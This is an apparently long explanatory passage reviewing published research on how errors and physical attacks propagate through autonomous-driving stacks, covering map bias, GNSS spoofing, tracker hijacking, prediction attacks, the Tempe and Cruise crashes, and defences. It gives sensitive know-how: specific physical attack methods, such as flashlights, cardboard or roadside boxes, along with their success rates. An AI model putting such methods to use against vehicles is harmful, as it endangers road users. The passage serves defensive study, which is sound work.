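In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that online map construction networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical. At a fork where one edge turns away and the other continues straight, the network may draw two straight edges and leave out the turn. Without any attack, the network MapTR made this kind of mistake in about a third of 100 asymmetrical scenes, and VectorMapNet did so in 60 of them. Only about 20% of the training scenes were asymmetrical, which probably contributes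 to the bias. MapTR also made the opposite mistake in 19 of 100 symmetrical scenes, so a bias toward symmetry doesn't explain all its errors.

The researchers simulated a bright flashlight or a printed board at the roadside, positioned to hide or disguise the part of the road that revealed the turn. They then gave MapTR's maps to a conventional path planner and measured the share of scenes in which the planner couldn't find a path to at least one destination point, and the share in which a planned path crossed the true edge of the road.

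| Condition | Destination unreachable | Planned path crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 10% |
| Flashlight | 44% | 27% |
| Printed board | 44% | 21% |

The first column comes from an attack meant to make the road look straight, and the second from one meant to make a turn appear to start too early. A missing turn may only cause a detour or a stop, but an early turn can lead the vehicle into a kerb.

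The flashlight attack, the more dangerous one, nearly tripled the share of unsafe paths but lowered the standard map accuracy score only from 47.1% to 44.4%. The score averages over every line on the map, while the planner may depend on a few metres of one road edge. Aiming the attack at the network's bias accounted for only part of the effect, since a random search for flashlight positions, with the same number of attempts, raised the share of unsafe paths to 22%.

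Adding lidar to the cameras reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. With GeMap, a network that used both, up to 27% of scenes had an unreachable destination and 18% had an unsafe path. In tests of VAD, an end-to-end driving model that draws a map internally, the average distance between the planned path and the reference path rose from 0.77 m to 3.71 m. This is an open-loop result, so it doesn't show whether the model would have recovered as it drove.

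Lou and colleagues repeated the attack on a real vehicle in eight places. With the flashlight, MapTR drew a straight road in all eight, though in one of them it had done so even without interference. The early-turn attack worked in three places with the flashlight and two with the board. The team checked only the map and did not use it to drive the vehicle. The effect weakens once the vehicle passes the light or board, so a planner that updates its path may have time to correct the mistake.

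Mapping errors can occur without an attacker. In one real-world test, a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of a turn, and this caused the network to draw a straight road. If vehicles upload their maps to a shared database, a mistake like this could reach other cars, although the researchers did not test that.

### A late lidar scan and a shifted position

Zhang and colleagues ran two small demonstrations of how timing and position errors can affect the rest of a driving system. They used recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and connected three published components: BEVFusion, which detects objects from camera and lidar data; AB3DMOT, which tracks them; and Trajectron++, which predicts their paths.

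In the first test, Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second while the camera images stayed current. BEVFusion put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle only 10 m ahead. At 15 m/s, a lidar scan that is one second old shows a stopped car 15 m further away than it is, so the camera and lidar data place the car at different distances. Earlier studies of misaligned sensors typically assumed delays of less than half a second. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that can slow perception by more than eight seconds, but they note that BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to lidar delays.

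In the second demonstration, the researchers shifted the ego vehicle's estimated position by less than 1 m before detection and tracking. Trajectron++ then predicted that another car would accelerate towards the ego vehicle. A constant shift would change only the car's apparent position on the map, but a changing shift would also change its apparent speed. For example, if the position error grows by 0.5 m in half a second, every tracked object appears to move 1 m/s faster or slower in the direction of the error.

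One example proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, and the researchers attribute the false forecast to "a certain perturbation", not a typical one. The demonstrations had no radar or separate obstacle detector, which might have found the missing vehicle. They also didn't include planning or control, so they don't show whether a car would have braked, swerved or ignored the error. Zhang and colleagues say that a full assessment requires more real-world evaluation.

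### Checking position, map and time

A receiver can check satellite signals for signs of spoofing, such as unusual power or several signals arriving from the same direction. Shen and colleagues note that more advanced attackers can evade these checks. Cryptographic signatures would prevent an attacker from forging signals, but not from recording real ones and replaying them.

Another approach is to compare the movement reported by the satellite receiver with the movement measured by the vehicle's own sensors. Slow drift is hard to detect this way. If a false position moves sideways by 0.1 m each second, the two measurements differ by only 0.1 m after one second, which is within the receiver's normal error in the earlier example. After ten seconds they differ by 1 m, but at 15 m/s a heading error of 0.4° in the motion sensors would produce the same difference even if the satellite position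 were correct.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) uses a neural network to track how this gap develops over time instead of judging each reading separately. On one dataset, the network detected both changes from normal driving to an attack within four readings, but two attacks are too few to establish how reliable it is.

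A careful attacker may also be able to keep the false route consistent with the car's real motion and with the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore argues that checking the numbers against one another may not be enough.

Lane markings provide more independent evidence. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called LD³, which compares the fused position with the car's position between the lane lines in the camera image. If the two positions differ too much, the car stops in its lane. In tests on recorded drives, LD³ detected every FusionRipper attack before the car reached the edge of its lane and raised no false alarms. In tests on a vehicle-sized platform, the platform stopped in the middle of its lane with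 LD³. Without it, the platform crossed the lane boundary and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

LD³ can't work where there are no lane markings, such as at many junctions. This mattered little against FusionRipper, because the attacker can't choose when the filter becomes vulnerable. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a road without markings. LD³ also assumes that nobody attacks the lane detector and localisation at the same time. Stopping in a lane may be dangerous on a highway, although a car that doesn't know its position can't safely look for the hard shoulder either.

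The same comparison can protect the lane detector. LaneGuard, developed by Sato, Wang and colleagues, compares the road shape in the camera image with public maps and a rough position estimate. LD³ and LaneGuard rest on opposite assumptions about which source is more likely to be wrong, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is.

Lou and colleagues argue that commercial planners rarely check their map inputs rigorously. A planner could compare a stored map with the map the vehicle builds as it drives. If the two differ by the same distance and angle everywhere, the vehicle's position or heading is probably wrong. If they differ in only one place, the road may have changed, or something may have distorted the camera images. The vehicle can then slow down until another sensor or a closer view resolves the difference. Lou and colleagues instead tried to reduce MapTR's bias by training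 it further on asymmetrical roads. When MapTR was under attack, the extra training lowered the rate of unreachable destinations by up to 11% and the rate of unsafe paths by only 3%.

The simplest timing check is to reject data that is too old. A limit of 0.1 s would have excluded the one-second-old lidar scan in the demonstration, as long as its timestamp was correct. If the delay occurs before the software adds the timestamp, or the lidar's clock is wrong, the old scan will appear new. The software can also detect a delay by comparing lidar and camera data. When the lidar data is delayed, objects moving relative to the vehicle appear offset from their camera positions along their direction of relative motion, while objects that are stationary relative to the vehicle still line up.

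Satellite spoofing can falsify time as well as position. If all the sensors have the same clock error, their data still line up with one another. Inside the vehicle, the danger arises when one sensor adopts the false time and another does not. The vehicle can use a local clock to detect a sudden jump in satellite time and keep the sensors synchronised until the receiver recovers. A quartz clock that runs fast by ten parts per million gains only 36 ms in an hour, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels about half a metre.

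## How tracking and prediction extend a brief error

Many sensor errors last only a frame or two. Tracking removes most of these by comparing each new detection with the object's recent history. But an error that gets into the history can outlast its cause, and prediction then extends it several seconds into the future.

### How a tracker creates, updates and deletes tracks

A track is the software's record of one object, including its position, velocity and usually its type. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common design. For each new frame, the tracker moves every track forward using its estimated velocity, then pairs the tracks with the new detections they overlap most. Finally, a Kalman filter like those used in localisation uses each paired detection to correct its track's position and velocity.

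Two settings control what happens to unmatched tracks and detections. The hit count is the number of frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker creates a track for it. The reserved age is the number of frames the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection. Jia and colleagues cite recommended values of 0.2 and 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames for a camera running at 30 frames a second. With these settings, a false object that appears in only one frame never becomes a track, and a real car that the detector misses in one frame keeps its track.

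An attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore succeed in about 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate of over 98%, and that the best road test at the time had reached 72%. If frames were independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 36% at a success rate of 98.3%, and about three in a billion at 72%. Real misses tend to cluster, for example while a car is in glare, so long runs of misses are more common than this calculation suggests.

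### How a displaced detection becomes a false speed

A simple filter updates an object's velocity like this:

new v = v + β·(z − x)/Δt

Here x is the position the filter predicted, z is the detected position, Δt is the time between frames, and β is the velocity gain, which sets how much the difference between z and x changes the estimated velocity. Suppose β is 0.2 and frames are 0.1 s apart. A detection that is 0.2 m too far to the left changes the estimated velocity by 0.2 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.4 m/s. If the prediction carries that change forward for three seconds, it adds 1.2 m of error to the forecast position, six times the original error.

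How the error develops depends on the detections that follow. The table compares a single displaced detection with a displacement that grows by 0.2 m each frame. It assumes that the filter also moves its position estimate halfway towards each detection. The forecast columns show only the effect of the false velocity.

| Frame | False speed, one displaced detection | Effect on 3 s forecast | False speed, growing displacement | Effect on 3 s forecast |
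|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.40 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 2 | 0.12 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.92 m/s | 2.8 m |
| 3 | −0.04 m/s | −0.1 m | 1.40 m/s | 4.2 m |

Two correct detections remove almost all of the single error, but the filter tracks the growing error as a car moving sideways at 2 m/s. After three frames, the forecast is wrong by more than the width of a 3.5 m lane.

### Tracker hijacking

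Jia and colleagues used this effect in an attack called tracker hijacking. An altered patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car's true position and report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the car's existing track, so the tracker matches the two and gives the track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true position again, but by then the track may have moved too far to match it.

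The two settings that normally remove errors prolong this one. The false track can continue for up to two seconds, and an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 30 m in that time. The real car has no track until the detector finds it in six frames, which takes 0.2 seconds, or 3 m of travel. A parked car can therefore seem to pull out, or a car ahead can seem to leave the lane. A shorter reserved age would remove the false track sooner, but the tracker would also lose real cars more often when the detector missed them.

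Tests of the attack used 20 recorded video clips, half with a parked car as the target and half with a car ahead. The attack had to alter two or three frames on average to succeed. When it altered three frames in a row, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. Altering one frame was enough in 30–50% of attempts under two of the filter settings.

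An attack succeeded if the car's true detection no longer matched any existing track. The researchers altered the video digitally instead of putting a patch on a real car, and they did not test whether a vehicle would brake or crash. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which Müller and colleagues misled a different type of tracker with projected light. Zhang and colleagues add that most tracking attacks assume a camera-only system, so it is uncertain how well these attacks would work against a vehicle that also uses lidar or radar.

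### When the software changes its mind about an object's type

A wrong label can break a track even if the object's position is correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo and Autoware use different tracking settings for different types of object, and make it harder to pair a detection with a track of another type. This helps avoid mixing up the tracks of neighbouring objects, but it can also prevent a mislabelled detection of a car from being paired with that car's existing track.

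Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a recorded nuScenes scene, using the same detector, tracker and predictor as in their lidar-delay test. They switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle", and the tracker started a separate track for the supposed motorcycle. After 0.5 seconds of wrong labels, the tracker deleted the original track and the car's motion history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car no longer had a forecast.

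This kind of attack doesn't need to hide the car or move its box by an exact distance, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to require less precision than most tracking attacks. They caution that the result depends on how the tracker and predictor work. A tracker that tolerated a temporary change of label would have kept the car's history.

A similar loss of history, not caused by an attack, contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. The software usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary.

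| Time before impact | Type assigned to the pedestrian | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
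| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane and fully in its path |

The software detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash, but it never predicted that she would cross the road. It might have predicted this if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, because it could then have used her observed velocity. The NTSB reports that the system recorded no sensor failures.

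The early forecasts mattered because there was still time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the vehicle was travelling at 72 km/h and was about 74 m from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Even with both limits, the vehicle could have stopped in about 42 m, not counting any delay before the brakes responded.

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The vehicle was still travelling at 63 km/h when its operator took the wheel just before the collision. The discarded history was one of several causes. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

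Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that the revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That estimate reflects many changes to the software, so it doesn't show how much difference the retained history alone would have made.

### False forecasts from small changes in a car's path

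Prediction can also go wrong when tracking is accurate. Learned predictors use small changes in a car's position, heading and speed as early signs of a turn or lane change. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who drives near the ego vehicle and makes such changes deliberately. The attacker's path could differ from a normal one by at most 1 m, and the car's speed and acceleration had to stay within the range of ordinary traffic.

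The attack, tested on three prediction models and three datasets, raised the average distance between the predicted and actual paths by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than 1.85 m, or half a lane, in the attacker's chosen direction. A shift that large would probably put the end of the forecast in a different lane.

The table shows how the result on one dataset, Apolloscape, changed with the size and duration of the attack.

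| Attack | Increase in average forecast error | Average sideways shift | Shifts over 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, path altered by up to 1 m | 239% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, path altered by up to 0.2 m | 86% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Forecasts over 3 s, path altered by up to 1 m | 142% | 0.95 m | 22% |

Altering the path by at most 0.2 m still shifted the forecast by well over a metre. Sustaining the error for three seconds was much harder because the forecasts in that period share many past positions, so the attacker can't choose the best path for each one separately.

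Models that were more accurate in normal traffic were not always more robust to attack. Trajectron++ had the lowest normal error on all three datasets, but a simpler model, FQA, had lower error under attack on two of them. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its error by 22% in normal conditions and by 31% under attack. A map gives the model information that the attacker's driving can't change.

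In one example, the attacker altered a car's path by up to 0.5 m over three seconds while it drove beside the ego vehicle. The average forecast error to the left grew from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, and the car seemed to be changing lanes. To give way, the ego vehicle would have had to brake at 12 m/s², more than the maximum of about 9.8 m/s² that the vehicle in the Tempe crash could reach on a road with ideal grip. The researchers also reproduced the attack against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

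*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to make the attacker's path more realistic. The attack raised prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it could make the ego vehicle leave the road or hit another vehicle. But in both studies the attacker has to drive a calculated path accurately, which Zhang and colleagues identify in their survey as the main practical difficulty.

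### A parked car that seems to move

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a moving attacker. They placed ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around a parked car. The extra lidar points from these objects changed the position, size or heading of the box that the detector drew around the car. As the ego vehicle approached, these changes looked like movement, and the predictor could forecast that the parked car would pull out.

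Most false forecasts are harmless. In a test with a real vehicle, two randomly placed pieces of cardboard produced a forecast that pointed away from the vehicle's path. The researchers then searched for positions that would make the forecast cross that path, and the vehicle's planner braked suddenly. But when the vehicle approached faster, its lidar measured the scene from different places, and the same cardboard no longer posed a threat.

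To deal with this, the researchers concentrated on the forecast made when the ego vehicle reached a chosen point on the road. They looked for errors that would be dangerous there at a range of approach speeds, then for object positions that would cause those errors. On recorded drives from nuScenes, the method reached a collision rate of up to 63%. Because the drives were recorded, this figure doesn't estimate how often real vehicles would crash. In tests with a real vehicle, the method worked at several speeds and succeeded more often than random placement or a simple search.

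The attacker in this study knows the victim's detector, tracker and predictor in detail. The researchers suggest that an attacker could get this information by deceiving the manufacturer's staff or taking apart an identical vehicle. This would be easier if the systems were open source.

### A bus that was slowing down

A history can also cause an error when the software relies on it for too long. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

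The car's software at first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and take the rear section with it. The car started braking too late, even though the rear section was directly ahead.

Remembering an object that has gone out of view is usually sensible, because the object is still there, but its remembered speed soon becomes out of date. If a bus travelling at 5 m/s starts to brake at 2 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed puts it 1 m too far ahead after one second and 4 m too far ahead after two. The Tempe vehicle's software had discarded useful history, and the San Francisco vehicle's software gave an old forecast more weight than the bus's visible movement.

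TTNews' *GM Cruise Recalls 300 Robotaxis After Crash* reports that Cruise called the collision a fender-bender and said no one was hurt. Cruise introduced the faulty software in January and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. It reported no other collisions from the same cause.

### Why complete systems may resist these attacks

Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and predictor and use them in place of a complete driving system. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that this can exaggerate an attack's effect. Apollo uses the type of neural predictor that Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, its forecast depends mainly on the lanes.

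Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no forecast if the object is moving too slowly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it would not forecast movement for the parked car in the attack by Lou and colleagues. But this protection depends on the car's measured speed, so a larger detection error might still make the car appear to move fast enough for Apollo to make a forecast.

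Ignoring apparent movement has its own risks. Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary. This would have prevented some false forecasts, but it also kept the software from using the pedestrian's real movement. A speed threshold is safer if the tracker keeps recording movement below it, because that history is then available when the object speeds up.

A more general obstacle is that the attacker must sustain the error. Zhang and colleagues consider a tracking attack possible if it succeeds in many frames but not all, because the tracker fills the gaps. They say a prediction attack requires a reliable error in every frame. An attack on tracking could supply that steady error, but they note that this would first require a precise and persistent attack on the detector, and that few researchers have studied the full combination.

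### Smoothing and data augmentation

Smoothing replaces each measured position with an average of the latest few. If frames are 0.1 s apart, averaging the latest three reduces a single displacement of 0.2 m to less than 0.07 m, and averaging the latest eleven reduces it to less than 0.02 m. But the eleven-frame average places a steadily moving object where it was half a second earlier. In the earlier braking example, a delay that long left the ego vehicle travelling at 34 km/h at the point where it should have stopped. Averaging also doesn't remove a steady drift, because the averaged positions drift at the same speed.

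Smoothing helped somewhat against the driving attack because the attacker's paths changed acceleration unusually often. Zhang, Hu and colleagues combined it with data augmentation, adding random but physically possible changes to some of the training paths, which teaches a model not to treat every small irregularity as a manoeuvre. The two methods together reduced the error under attack by 26% but increased the error in normal traffic by 11%. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the defences.

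Smoothing every path only after training was less effective. It reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%, because the models had learned from unsmoothed paths. The researchers then tried smoothing only the paths whose acceleration varied suspiciously. This reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the normal error by 6%. The detector they used to find these paths caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths, so if one path in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it caught.

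In the false lane-change example, smoothing and augmentation during training reduced the average shift from 1.27 m to 0.91 m. The predicted paths still crossed, but the required braking fell from 12 to 6 m/s². An ordinary car can brake that hard, but doing so could surprise a driver behind it.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, achieved a better trade-off by combining data augmentation with adversarial training. Their predictor performed 46% better under attack and only 3% worse on normal data. When connected to a planner, the predictor also significantly reduced the rate of severe accidents such as collisions and road departures.

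These methods use an object's measured path, so they can't help if the tracker has deleted that path because of a wrong label. Uber addressed this by keeping an object's history when its label changed. A tracker that does this still has to check that the old and new detections are close enough in position and speed to be the same object, or it could give a cyclist the history of a passing car.

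## How planning and feedback enlarge an error

Errors in detection, localisation, tracking and prediction give the planner a slightly wrong position, speed or forecast. The planner must then choose one manoeuvre, such as either yielding or proceeding at a junction. Feedback from the vehicle's movement can then shrink or enlarge the error.

### Choosing between two manoeuvres

Many planners give each possible manoeuvre a penalty score, which may include collision risk, delay and hard braking, and then carry out the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Each score can change smoothly as the inputs change, but the choice changes abruptly when a different manoeuvre's score becomes the lowest.

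Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a road while another car approaches from 60 m away at 12 m/s. The car will arrive in 5 s and the ego vehicle needs 4 s to cross, so the margin m is 1 s. Waiting has a fixed penalty of 3.5, and crossing has a penalty of 10·e^(−m), which falls as the margin grows.

| Measured speed of the other car | Margin | Cost of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 m/s | 1.00 s | 3.68 | Wait |
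| 11.8 m/s | 1.08 s | 3.38 | Cross |
| 11.6 m/s | 1.17 s | 3.10 | Cross |

The choice changes at about 11.9 m/s, so underestimating the car's speed by 1% is enough to change it. In the earlier tracking example, a 0.2 m position error in one detection changed the estimated speed by 0.4 m/s, more than three times the error needed here.

A wrong choice between two options with nearly equal costs isn't necessarily dangerous. The true margin is still 1 s, and the cost of crossing is only 0.18 higher than that of waiting. The risk is greater if the planner keeps switching between them. When the speed estimate fluctuates around 11.9 m/s, the ego vehicle may start to cross and then stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops 1.5 m further forward, possibly with its front in the other car's lane.

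Engineers can reduce this switching with hysteresis, which lets a new manoeuvre replace the current one only if its cost is lower by a set amount. If that amount is 0.5, the ego vehicle keeps waiting until the cost of crossing falls below 3.0, which requires a speed error of nearly 0.5 m/s. But a vehicle already crossing will also take longer to abandon the manoeuvre when the risk actually rises.

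*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes what may be a related problem on a full-size car. The researchers drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars, using a small lidar-based version of Autoware, and altered the lidar data during the drive. In completed runs, the software kept an average of at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within 5 m, but it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames. The researchers think this may have stopped the planner from settling on a stable path, and that even a brief miss could lead to a collision. They inferred this from the runs and did not test it separately.

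### Stopping for an empty lane

An error can also make a planner too cautious. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision or block an emergency route, even though it may look like the safe choice.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for such decisions in three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware. They added ordinary objects and road users that should have made no difference, such as boxes beside the road, and gave the planners exact information about them, so perception errors played no part. The search found nine flaws. Eight could keep a vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

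Because of a flaw in Apollo's planner, an error of one centimetre in the position of each of two boxes beside a lane could change whether the vehicle stopped or drove on. The planner kept 0.4 m clear beside every static obstacle and assumed that the vehicle was 2.11 m wide. If someone put a cardboard box just outside each line of a 2.7 m lane, the planner calculated a free width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m and treated the empty lane as blocked. With each box 10 cm outside its line, the free width would be 2.10 m and the vehicle would still stop. At 11 cm, it would be 2.12 m and the vehicle could drive on.

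Autoware kept an even larger distance of 1.2 m. In a simulation, the vehicle stopped about 10 m before two boxes well clear of the lane, and it was still there half an hour later. The researchers checked the code and confirmed that it would never move.

Other flaws involved the planner's rules for giving way. At a stop sign, Apollo kept a list of road users that had arrived first. This list could include bicycles parked off the road, and the vehicle then waited for them indefinitely. A car following closely behind and near the lane line could also make the ego vehicle give up a necessary lane change.

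Ordinary tests can miss these flaws because the planner's decision changes suddenly rather than gradually. The researchers' tool, PlanFuzz, measured how close each numerical comparison in the code was to changing its result and prioritised object positions that brought it closer. It found a flaw in 46 seconds on average, compared with 208 seconds without this guidance. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours.

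A smaller safety distance would prevent some needless stops but leave less room for errors in an obstacle's estimated position. One compromise would be to accept narrow gaps only at low speed.

Wan and colleagues also describe a video of a Waymo vehicle that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected that the planner was at fault but could not confirm it.

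Needless stops also occur in more recent tests of learned driving models. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Interfuser, an end-to-end model whose safety controller restricts its actions. Even without an attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of a simulated route because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily.

### How feedback shrinks or enlarges an error

A simple equation describes how an error changes as the vehicle keeps steering:

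e(k+1) = a·e(k) + d

Here e(k) is the vehicle's sideways distance from its intended path after k steps, d is the error added at each step, and a is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. If a is 0.9, the controller removes a tenth of the existing error at every step. With d = 0.05 m, the error grows until a tenth of it equals 0.05 m, so the error settles at 0.5 m. For any a between 0 and 1, the error settles at d/(1 − a). If a is above 1, the error keeps growing.

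| a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 m | 0.50 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.98 | 0.46 m | 1.59 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.00 | 0.50 m | 2.50 m | No limit |
| 1.05 | 0.63 m | 10.5 m | No limit |

After ten steps, the results differ by only 0.3 m, so a short test could miss the difference between a stable system and an unstable one. A stable system can still be unsafe. In the road-patch study by Sato and colleagues, a car left its highway lane after moving 0.735 m sideways. With a = 0.98, the error passes that distance after 18 steps, even though it eventually stops growing.

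After the distortion ends and d returns to zero, the remaining error halves about every seven steps if a is 0.9. If a is 1.05, the error doubles about every 14 steps, so even a brief distortion can eventually cause a large deviation.

A delay between measurement and steering can make an error grow, because the controller responds to a deviation that has already changed and may push the vehicle too far the other way. Steering too strongly can have the same effect. If the controller stops receiving measurements, a small heading error can carry the vehicle steadily further from its intended path. The equation leaves out steering limits and any intervention by a driver or other software, so the 10.5 m figure illustrates this growth but does not predict a real car's path.

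### A stability test for imperfect perception

Perception can alternate between working and failing, so a real system doesn't have a single value of a. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this without modelling the neural network. It treats the network's output as the true state of the world plus two kinds of error, random measurement noise and misdetection. During a misdetection, the vehicle ahead disappears from the output for a while. A Markov chain describes when this happens, so the chance of a change depends only on whether perception is working at that moment.

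The same group's *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third error, a bias of limited size, and uses discrete steps. Its equation closely resembles the one above:

x(k+1) = A_i·x(k) + noise + bias

Here x contains the errors in the ego vehicle's distance and speed relative to the car ahead, and the matrix A_i takes the place of a. The value of A_i depends on i, which indicates whether perception currently detects the car.

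To test for stability, engineers look for a positive weight P_i for each state of perception. They must choose the weights so that, leaving aside noise and bias, the expected weighted square of the error falls at every step. If x were a single number, the condition would be:

a_i²·Σ_j p_ij·P_j < P_i

where p_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j. If suitable weights exist, the average squared error stays within a limit.

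For example, suppose a is 0.9 when perception detects the car and 1.05 when it misses it. In the simulation from the second paper, a miss continues to the next step with a probability of 0.7 and a detection with a probability of 0.8. Misses therefore last 3.3 steps on average and make up 40% of the time. Weights of 1 for a miss and 0.54 for a detection satisfy the condition:

- after a miss, 1.05² × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.54) = 0.95, which is less than 1
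- after a detection, 0.9² × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.54) = 0.51, which is less than 0.54

The system is stable even though errors grow 40% of the time. If misses and detections both last three times as long, averaging 10 and 15 steps respectively, perception still fails 40% of the time. But no weights then satisfy the condition, and the average squared error eventually grows by about 1.5% per step. Most drives would still look stable, because errors shrink more during detections than they grow during misses, but a few very long runs of misses produce errors large enough to dominate the average. Stability therefore depends on how long misses and detections last as well as on the detection rate.

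The first paper also gives a limit on the average squared error once the system has settled:

E[xᵀx] ≤ γ₃·c₁/(γ₁·γ₂)

Here c₁ measures how much perception noise the controller passes on to the vehicle, and γ₁ is related to how quickly the controller reduces the error. γ₃ and γ₂ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the weight matrices. If the other terms stay the same, doubling c₁ or halving γ₁ doubles the limit. A controller that responds more strongly may reduce errors faster, but it also responds more strongly to noise. The limit applies to an average, so an individual drive can still exceed it.

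Yan and colleagues used these results to design a cruise controller and compared it in simulation with three common alternatives. Misses lasted a quarter of a second on average. All four controllers were stable when misses took up about 11% of the time and the car ahead drove at a constant speed. When misses took up about 43% of the time and the car ahead varied its speed, only the new controller remained stable, and the others failed, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. In the second paper's simulation, a widely used car-following model also failed to settle at the desired distance, and some of its runs entered the collision zone.

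The analysis assumes that the vehicle's errors follow linear equations and that engineers know how often perception fails. It also assumes that the controller still receives the other car's relative speed when perception has lost that car's position. A tracker could supply that speed, but only for a short time. The stability condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

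### Learned drivers in unfamiliar situations

Models trained to imitate human drivers tend to make more mistakes in situations that are rare in their training data. A distortion that pushes the ego vehicle half a metre to one side can put it in such a situation, so the model may keep making errors after the distortion has ended.

Ross and Bagnell calculated in 2010 how much a model's mistakes could compound. Suppose a model chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and a drive lasts T steps. It makes εT such mistakes on average. If each one can spoil the rest of the drive, the total number of bad steps could approach εT², their upper bound.

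Interactive training reduces this risk. The model drives, and an expert provides the correct action for the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. If the model learns to recover quickly, the bound falls to roughly εT, which for ε = 0.001 and T = 200 is 0.2 bad steps instead of 40. These are worst-case limits, so a model trained only on recordings may make far fewer than 40.

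The calculation works best for a choice among a few separate actions. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, a model could be within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's angle at every step without ever matching it exactly. Every action would then count as wrong, and the bound would be useless.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems, the error of a simple learned policy in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times the achievable training error, up to a limit, where H is the number of steps. 1.05^H is about 11.5 after 50 steps and about 17,000 after 200, although the error may reach the limit well before then.

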